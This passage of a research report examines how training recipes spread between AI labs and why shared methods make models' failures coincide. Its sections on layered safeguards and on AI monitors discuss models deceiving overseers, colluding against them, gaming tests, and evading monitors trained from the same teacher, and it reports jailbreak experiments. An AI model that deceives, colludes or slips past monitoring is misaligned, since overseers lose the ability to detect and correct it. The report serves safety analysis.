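Anthropic also suspects that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless-sounding replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, to teach its own model to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's replies to teach a behaviour that Anthropic had not been trying to give Claude. In that case, training one model on another's outputs doesn't always make the two more alike.

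When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A student model trained on the collected outputs would have learned from at least two versions of Claude, so safety evidence about either version would be only partly relevant to the student.

Early in 2026, OpenAI made accusations similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and Lawfare, a legal affairs site, mentions a Google report of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave its largest figure later, in a letter of June 10 described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba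 did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It published no logs that an outsider could check, and it has an interest in the outcome, since it argues in the same post for keeping export controls on chips. The larger gap is that Anthropic could see requests but not training runs, so it has good evidence that somebody collected the answers but weaker evidence about which finished model was trained on them. The MiniMax case comes closest to closing that gap, because Anthropic could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans and then saw the model released.

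### The US agencies' list of teachers

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax again and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns.

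For several of the companies, the advisory pairs teachers with students. That is exactly the information one would want when looking for flaws that two labs' models share. Unfortunately the pairs don't all hold up. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Sorted by release date, the list looks like this:

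| Released | Teachers the agencies name for V3 and R1 |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

(OpenAI never sold models under the last two names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.)

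So eight of the twelve teachers came out after the student they supposedly taught. The agencies may have meant later versions, because DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and kept releasing models in the V3 line until December. The May version of R1 could have been trained on Claude 3.7's outputs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the stated period ended in mid-2025, so it doesn't fit whichever versions of R1 and V3 the agencies meant. At least one of the students, the teachers and the dates must be wrong.

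The agencies' list for MiniMax has the same problem. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the teachers of M2, which MiniMax had released in October. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and counts one Google image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana.

The copying may still have happened. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough, and the agencies may have better evidence than they published. But the list can't support the claim that the original R1 was trained on Claude's outputs, and anyone checking that model for inherited flaws should consider only GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible sources.

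The agencies' claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not appear to have that problem. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that a White House official had already made the accusation in July, within days of K3's release. Moonshot says K3 performs almost as well as Fable, which is consistent with the accusation but also with Moonshot having caught up without Fable's data.

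The agencies advise US companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which could affect safety evidence. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. Outside safety testers are especially likely to look suspicious because large safety evaluations have all three signs of distillation that Anthropic describes: huge volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on a few abilities. The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers, but a tester who wasn't told would unknowingly evaluate different answers from those the public gets.

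### Denials and the charge of double standards

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but DeepSeek had replied to earlier versions of the charge. When it submitted its R1 paper to *Nature*, its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure of this but noted that other labs' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without such examples. Even if DeepSeek didn't need them, it may still have used them.

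In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books and used no synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it did not include on purpose.

One of these denials covers only pretraining, and the other covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. Neither covers answers from Claude or the use of Claude as a grader, so DeepSeek and Anthropic could both be telling the truth. The remark about web pages also describes how behaviour can spread unintentionally, since any lab that collects recent web text will also collect other labs' model outputs.

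In July, China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That is a fair point about pretraining, which takes months, but a weak one about post-training if MiniMax really could switch teacher models in a day. The ministry's reply to the September advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls the charges baseless and threatens countermeasures if the US acts on them. The foreign ministry called them smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knows, the companies have rebutted the specific allegations.

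The commerce ministry is right that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation from Chinese models. NVIDIA's reports do. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) adds that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2. These companies used models that had been released for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraud and broken terms of service.

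Permission matters greatly in law, but a student model learns the same thing from an answer whether or not the copying was permitted. Permitted and unpermitted copying can also occur in the same chain of models. The US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If they are right, and if some of that influence survived into K2.5, then GPT-4o also had a little influence on Inkling, and Thinking Machines could not have known this from Moonshot's list of sources.

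Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a different inconsistency. On September 1 the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright fight with the *New York Times* and other publishers, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later the three agencies condemned Chinese labs for training on text generated by American models. The best answer is that the Chinese labs allegedly got around access controls, while the American labs mostly trained on text from the open web. The Next Web accepts this distinction but calls it narrower than the agencies' framing suggests, and adds that distillation is "not obviously illegal".

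In *The distillation panic*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert agrees that some Chinese labs are breaking into model services to get more out of them, and he wants this stopped. But he fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will discredit an ordinary technique. In an earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he argued that most of what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data.

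The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on April 15 as H.R. 8283, targets foreign adversaries who extract key features of closed American models. The bill would require official assessments of such extraction, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). In July the bill had still not advanced further, and Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) called for four changes before it did. One complaint was that the bill defines extraction too broadly because it relies on violations of companies' terms of service. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should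 determine how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict anything.

The assessments might be more useful for safety than the sanctions, but only if they identified which model had learned from which rather than just listing companies.

Accusations of copying also arise among labs in China. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro had copied from Alibaba's Qwen. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's research division replied that it had not built the model by further training anyone else's. The claim was about the model's weights, and it was unusually open to checking because both companies had released theirs for anyone to compare.

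### The Mercor breach

Labs also buy much of their post-training data, often from the same few companies. One of these, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack and said that outside investigators were looking into it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

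Most of the other details come from the hackers. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It posted samples that appeared to show internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. Reports that the hackers had also obtained clients' data sets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

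The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) cites court filings and the hackers' own claims that the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, 211 gigabytes of user records, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. If those figures are right, the interviews and identity documents make up nearly three quarters of the data and have little to do with how anyone trains a model. The rest could still contain training secrets, because even a few megabytes of instructions to annotators could reveal what a lab is trying to teach.

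Mercor's clients reacted differently. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, according to *Wired*'s reporting, as relayed by The Next Web. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. The Next Web's article is inconsistent about Anthropic. Its summary mentions an investigation, but its main text reports that Anthropic made no public comment.

Meta's reaction suggests it thought something valuable might have been exposed, though it might have paused simply because it didn't know whether anything had been. There is no public evidence that any rival has trained a model on what the hackers took. The breach is therefore good evidence that one supplier held several labs' secrets, but very weak evidence that a recipe spread.

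### How a supplier can spread its standards without a leak

A supplier can make its clients' models more alike without leaking anything. Suppose a doctor working for the supplier writes a rubric for questions about painkillers. An answer gets one point each for naming a suitable drug, the dose, the daily maximum and the symptoms that call for a doctor. It gets nothing for asking what other medicines the patient takes. If two labs buy rubrics written to this pattern and train on them, both will reward their models for the same four details and neither will reward asking about other medicines.

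In each lab's reinforcement learning, an answer that covers all four items scores 4, whether or not it asks about other medicines. GRPO gives equal advantages to answers to the same prompt with equal scores, so training never favours asking. If one lab also penalizes length, it will train its model to leave the question out. Both models may then fail to warn about the same dangerous combination of drugs, even though neither lab has seen the other's recipe.

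Contracts limit how much a data supplier can reuse one lab's work for another. Mercor sells data made to order, and a lab would object if it found its own rubrics in a rival's hands. But contracts can't easily stop a specialist who works for two clients in a year from bringing the same idea of a good answer to both. The supplier's training materials and quality checks will also reflect what earlier clients liked. Labs rarely publish the rubrics they buy, so outsiders can't tell how much overlap there is, and it could be slight.

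Testing might not reveal the gap either. If a lab buys its medical evaluation from the company that wrote its medical training data, the test is likely to omit the same question, and the model will get full marks. Several labs also share a supplier of safety tests, the security company Irregular.

### Staff moves and trade-secret suits

Engineers at the leading labs often change jobs, and they take their experience with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper and a member of the InstructGPT team, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. He moved to Thinking Machines in 2025, months before it published its article on on-policy distillation. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so an engineer there can join a rival the next day but may not take the old employer's files.

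Staff who move between labs mostly bring knowledge of methods. A technical report describes the recipe that worked, but someone who worked on it also remembers which recipes failed and which warning signs mattered. This knowledge may well include safety practice, such as how to notice that a model is gaming its tests, but nobody outside the labs can measure how much of it spreads this way.

Lawsuits have so far provided little detail about how recipes spread. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it hired away xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI runs its data centres. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had alleged misconduct by former employees without showing that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. She allowed xAI to file a new version. The complaint gave only xAI's account, and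 it did not establish that anything from xAI's recipe had reached an OpenAI model.

Prosecutors got further in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, which Axios cites as background to the distillation dispute. The Justice Department indicted him in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while working with two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. But the files mainly concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, which are needed to train a model but have little influence on how it behaves.

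### The document behind Claude's character

In late November 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of a text about its own values and priorities. Models often invent such text, so the passages alone were weak evidence of a real document. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that they were based on a real document and that Anthropic had used it in training, including in SFT. In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer version as Claude's constitution and gave up its copyright, so any other lab may train on it.

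In this leak, unlike the others, the developer confirmed what had come out. The document describes intended behaviour, including what Claude should refuse and how it should treat human oversight. It doesn't contain the example conversations, the grading or the number of training steps used to turn the text into behaviour, so a second lab could adopt all of it and still get a model that follows the constitution badly despite knowing it well. No lab has announced a model trained on it, though any lab's crawler could have collected the text from the web since January.

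### How strong the evidence is for each channel

A channel can give different labs' models a common flaw only if something leaves one lab and another lab trains on it or with it. The evidence for the first step is usually much better than for the second. The table ranks channels by the evidence for both steps together, from strongest to weakest.

| Channel | Did it leave the first lab? | Did it reach another lab's training? | What it carries |
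|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of open-weight models | Yes, developers released the weights | Yes, the users report it | Data and behaviour |
| Unauthorized copying of closed models' answers | Probably, from several companies' accounts of their own traffic | Likely in some cases, but the published pairs are unreliable | Data, behaviour and grading |
| Staff moves | Yes, as experience | Almost certainly, in unknown amounts | Method |
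| Shared data suppliers | Labs do share them | Plausible, with no rubric traced to two labs | Data and grading |
| Claude's constitution | Yes, confirmed and then published | Not shown | Intended behaviour, including safeguards |
| The Mercor breach | Unconfirmed for training secrets | Not shown | Possibly data and method |

I have in effect ranked these routes by how well an outsider can trace a particular influence to a particular model, which is hardly possible with staff moves. One could argue for putting staff moves second, since nobody disputes that they happen.

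Safeguards spread less easily than the rest of a post-training recipe. Anthropic's constitution describes some of them, and answers copied from Claude may include some refusals, but Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers are separate systems that run on its own servers. A lab that copies Claude's answers, hires Anthropic's engineers and buys from Anthropic's suppliers still has to build its own classifiers.

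## Theory: when shared methods make failures coincide

Two models with a common flaw may still fail on different requests, and two models with nothing in common will sometimes fail together by chance. To tell whether their failures are related, we compare how often both fail with how often they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each of two systems fails on a fraction $p$ of requests. If a failure in one tells us nothing about the other, both fail on a fraction $p^2$. If their failures have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when the systems always fail together, the fraction is

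$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the probability that both systems fail on the same request is $0.0001 + 0.00099 \approx 0.0011$, about eleven times what it would be if their failures were independent. Once one system has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same request is 10.9% instead of 1%.

If two systems each fail on half of requests, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures means both fail on 27.5% of requests, instead of the 25% expected if failures were independent. If each fails once in 10,000 requests, the same correlation makes joint failures about a thousand times as common as under independence. Weak correlations therefore matter most for very safe systems, where developers would most like to estimate the joint failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

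### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this statistically. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more. A separate, heavily tested program supplied the correct answers.

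The versions were very reliable: six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 126. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that would show it. The shared faults also appeared across the two universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

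Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion was fairly modest, since they had tested one problem and fairly short programs, and they thought voting might still help, though less than the independence assumption predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got much the same result. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from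 different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures and two better ones could always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting doesn't correct mistakes that most of the group share.

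### Why some inputs defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input $x$. It measures how hard that input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs

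$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $p$, the average of $\theta$, is the failure rate of a typical program. The variance is zero, and failures are independent, only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely. The variance takes the place of $\rho\,p(1-p)$ in the earlier formula.

Suppose one prompt in a hundred is hard, so that half of all models fail on it, and no model fails on the other 99. A typical model then fails on 0.5% of prompts. If failures were independent, two models picked at random would fail together on 0.0025% of prompts. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many, even if their developers took no methods from each other.

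Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of coincident failures in a case they thought realistic, in which a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. An engineer who assumed independent failures would expect to need five versions to bring a majority vote below one failure in a billion, but would actually need seventeen. If most programs fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on that input.

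Models from different labs would therefore have correlated failures even if the labs shared no methods. So correlated failures in two released models are weak evidence of a common recipe unless the comparison accounts for how hard the test questions were. A shared recipe can, however, make more inputs hard for every model trained with it, as the painkiller rubrics described earlier would.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how failures coincide, since the chance of a shared error varies from input to input. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that the failures of programs written by twelve language models overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs. Two models' failures could likewise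 be weakly correlated on everyday requests but strongly correlated on jailbreaks.

Testing can also make failures more correlated. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Labs that tune their models against the same safety benchmark could face the same trade-off. Each model would get safer, but the failures left in all of them would be the ones the benchmark misses.

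Nuclear engineers deal with this problem by looking for the shared cause. A reactor has several backup generators so that one breakdown doesn't leave it without power, but in 2011 a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of those at Fukushima Daiichi. In a simple version of common-cause analysis, engineers assume that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that also disable all its backups. If each component fails with probability $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, two components fail together with probability $0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.1. Using $\beta$ has the advantage that engineers then look for a physical cause, such as a shared cable or a low-lying basement. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers alter their designs to remove such causes, and suggested that software might need equivalent methods.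 For language models, possible shared causes would include data, teacher models, reward models and training software.

### Monoculture and shared components

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a method can do harm even under normal conditions and when the method is better than what it replaces. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm but gives both the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

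If two firms hire in turn using the same algorithm to rank candidates, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own ranking, it would have another chance to spot someone the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does best by adopting it, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either one's first choice is better on average than its own second choice. The second is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

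Sharing the algorithm caused a loss of about 4% in one example with three candidates, but it does no harm under Plackett-Luce, a common model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The hiring result applies only loosely to AI safety. It depends on firms competing for candidates whom only one firm can hire, whereas one model's harmful answer doesn't prevent another model from giving a safe one. The incentive does carry over. A lab that adopts the best published recipe may improve its own model, and has no reason to consider the loss to everyone who wanted an independent second opinion.

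Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) made this worry testable in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems which share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will more often fail the same people. They measured this by dividing the observed rate at which all the systems fail a person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the pair of systems at the start of this section, with a correlation of 0.1, this ratio would be about 11.

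In the data experiments, small classifiers predicted outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some sets of classifiers were trained on the same people's records, and others on separate samples from the same population. Sharing records generally led to more joint failures, though not always. Individual error rates were nearly identical either way, so testing the classifiers one at a time would not have revealed the difference.

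Sharing an underlying model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues expected image classifiers built on one pretrained model, CLIP, to fail together more often than classifiers trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the same collection of celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training reduced this effect. In the language experiments, classifiers were about as likely to fail together when the training method left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged as when it changed them all. The number of things two labs have in common is therefore a poor predictor of how often their models will fail together.

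*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) offers a partial explanation by separating two sources of error. Some errors come from random choices made during training, and another run on the same data may well avoid them. Others occur on every run because the data contain nothing from which a model could learn the right answer. Suppose a training procedure gets a given input wrong 20% of the time. Five models trained on five independent data sets would all get it wrong with probability $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. If the error depends entirely on the data and all five models use one data set, the probability that they all get it wrong is still 20%.

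The proofs concern simple classifiers, but the distinction is useful for recipes. The three Greek reasoning models described earlier scored differently because of their random seeds, so rerunning that recipe with a new seed could fix a bad result. But if a kind of request is missing from a recipe's data, rerunning the recipe won't add it, and a second lab that trains on the same data will have the same gap.

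### Safety techniques that share failure modes

Correlated failures also matter within a single model, because labs rely on several layers of protection and hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single safeguard.

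Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Two train a model on preference feedback, either from people (RLHF) or from another model (RLAIF). In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and their combined work is used to train a stronger one. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

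They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to pay for the technique in money or performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be safe early in training.
- **Collusion:** models cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
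- **Judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** models carry over the wrong lesson from their safety training to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
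| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

(Dung and Mai's own table clears iterated amplification of deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. The ratings above follow the text.)

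RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to existing recipes, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so stacking them gives much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since generalization is the only condition that could make both fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

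They call the analysis exploratory and uncertain, and say that their lists of techniques and conditions are not exhaustive. The ratings come mostly from argument rather than measurement. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could be among the more independent layers. A "Yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition, so two techniques with the same row of answers could still fail on different occasions. The table can therefore suggest where to look for correlation, but it can't supply a value of $\rho$.

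### The case for uniform methods

Whether correlation between labs' failures is bad depends on what counts as a disaster. If one dangerous model can cause a catastrophe even when every other lab's model is safe, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one lab fails. Correlation lowers that chance, as long as each lab's own chance of failure stays the same.

If four labs each have a 5% chance of building a dangerous model, and either all of them do or none does, the chance of at least one failure is 5%. If their failures are independent, that chance rises to $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%, while the chance that all four fail drops from 5% to $0.05^4$, about 0.0006%. The middle row of the table shows the case where half of each lab's risk comes from a cause common to all four.

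| How the four labs' failures are related | At least one fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| They always fail together | 5% | 5% |
| Half of each lab's risk has a common cause | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Independent | 18.5% | 0.0006% |

The expected number of dangerous models is 0.2 in every row. Correlation changes only whether the failures occur together or separately. To reduce the overall risk to 5%, four independent labs would each have to cut their own risk to about 1.3%.

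Uniformity could also lower each lab's risk. Researchers can concentrate on one kind of model, and what they learn about failures at one lab is likely to apply to the others. A fix found at one lab can work at all four. An early, minor failure at one lab would also clearly warn the rest, whereas a lab with an unusual method might get no warning from other labs' mistakes. On this view, a lab that uses its own method, even with somewhat less capable models, adds more risk than another lab following the common recipe.

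This argument is strong when one model can cause a catastrophe alone and nobody can stop it. It is weaker if safe models could help contain a dangerous one, because then it matters a great deal whether any safe models are left. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if advanced AIs are built alike, whether the first is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are. Everyone's safety would then depend on getting one recipe right.

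The argument also assumes that labs share the parts of a recipe that make models safe. There is some reason to doubt this, because reasoning methods and data have so far spread more easily than safeguards. A lab that copies only the capabilities may have a much higher risk than 5%, while still sharing the original's flaws. Partial sharing, shown in the table's middle row, gives up about half of the benefit of full uniformity and still makes a failure of all four labs 4,000 times as likely as under independence.

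### Which safety arguments need independence

A developer that uses one model to check another needs their failures to be at least partly independent. Suppose a coding agent writes a harmful change in one task out of 1,000, and in tests a monitor misses 5% of harmful changes. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected harmful change in 20,000 tasks. But if the agent and the monitor learned from the same teacher model, the monitor might miss half of the harmful changes this agent writes, and the true figure would be one in 2,000. The developer needs to know the monitor's miss rate on this agent's harmful changes, which a general test set may not measure.

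The same goes for switching to a rival's model when one's own has failed. Because the switch happens only after a failure, the relevant number is the rival's failure rate on those occasions, not its average rate. With the figures at the start of this section, that rate would be 10.9% instead of 1%. Votes among several models, layered safeguards and panels of AI judges also depend on independence. Five judges trained on the same preference data may agree because they are right or because they share a bias.

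A second model is often worth having even if it is only partly independent of the first. In tests of coding agents by Nogueira and colleagues, votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought, but only 24% when one model had written all five. A different model is usually a better check than another copy, but a developer shouldn't claim the full benefit of independence without evidence.

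For extremely rare failures, that evidence may be impossible to get. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't establish independence between programs at very high levels of reliability, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. This is a serious obstacle for a safety claim like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, which sets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. A developer who knows nothing about the correlation between two safeguards can safely say only that both will fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails.

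Other safety arguments hold regardless of how correlated the models' failures are. A direct test of one model in its intended use doesn't depend on how other models behave. Total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each model. The chance that at least one of several models fails is at most the sum of their individual risks, whether or not the failures are independent. For the four labs, that upper limit is 20%, only slightly above the 18.5% chance if failures are independent.

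If a lab says its model is probably safe because a similar model passed testing, it is assuming that the two behave alike. It can't then also count the similar model as an independent check against the same kind of failure.

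## Controlled experiments: does the same recipe produce the same failures?

The most direct way to test whether models with a common recipe behave alike is to run one recipe on many base models and compare the results. Chang and colleagues did this with 150 small models. Their base models came from DataDecide, a public suite in which the Allen Institute pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 25 mixes of text, with three runs per mix that differ only in the random seed.

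Chang and colleagues put each of the 75 base models through Tülu 3's SFT and DPO stages twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They stopped before reinforcement learning, which adds no safety data. Every finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a classifier judged which answers were refusals. A model that refuses a prompt in 15 of its 20 answers has a failure rate of 25% on that prompt.

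To compare two models, they correlated the models' failure rates across all the prompts. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. The researchers corrected for this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well each model's failure rates agree between two halves of its own answers. For one typical pair of models built on the same base model, the correction raised the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985.

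### Which prompts get past a model

In the last column of this table, a prompt "reliably" gets past a model if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Chance that a prompt which reliably gets past one also reliably gets past the other |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training recipe, pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
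| Post-training recipe and pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Post-training recipe only | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 mixes, and it surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

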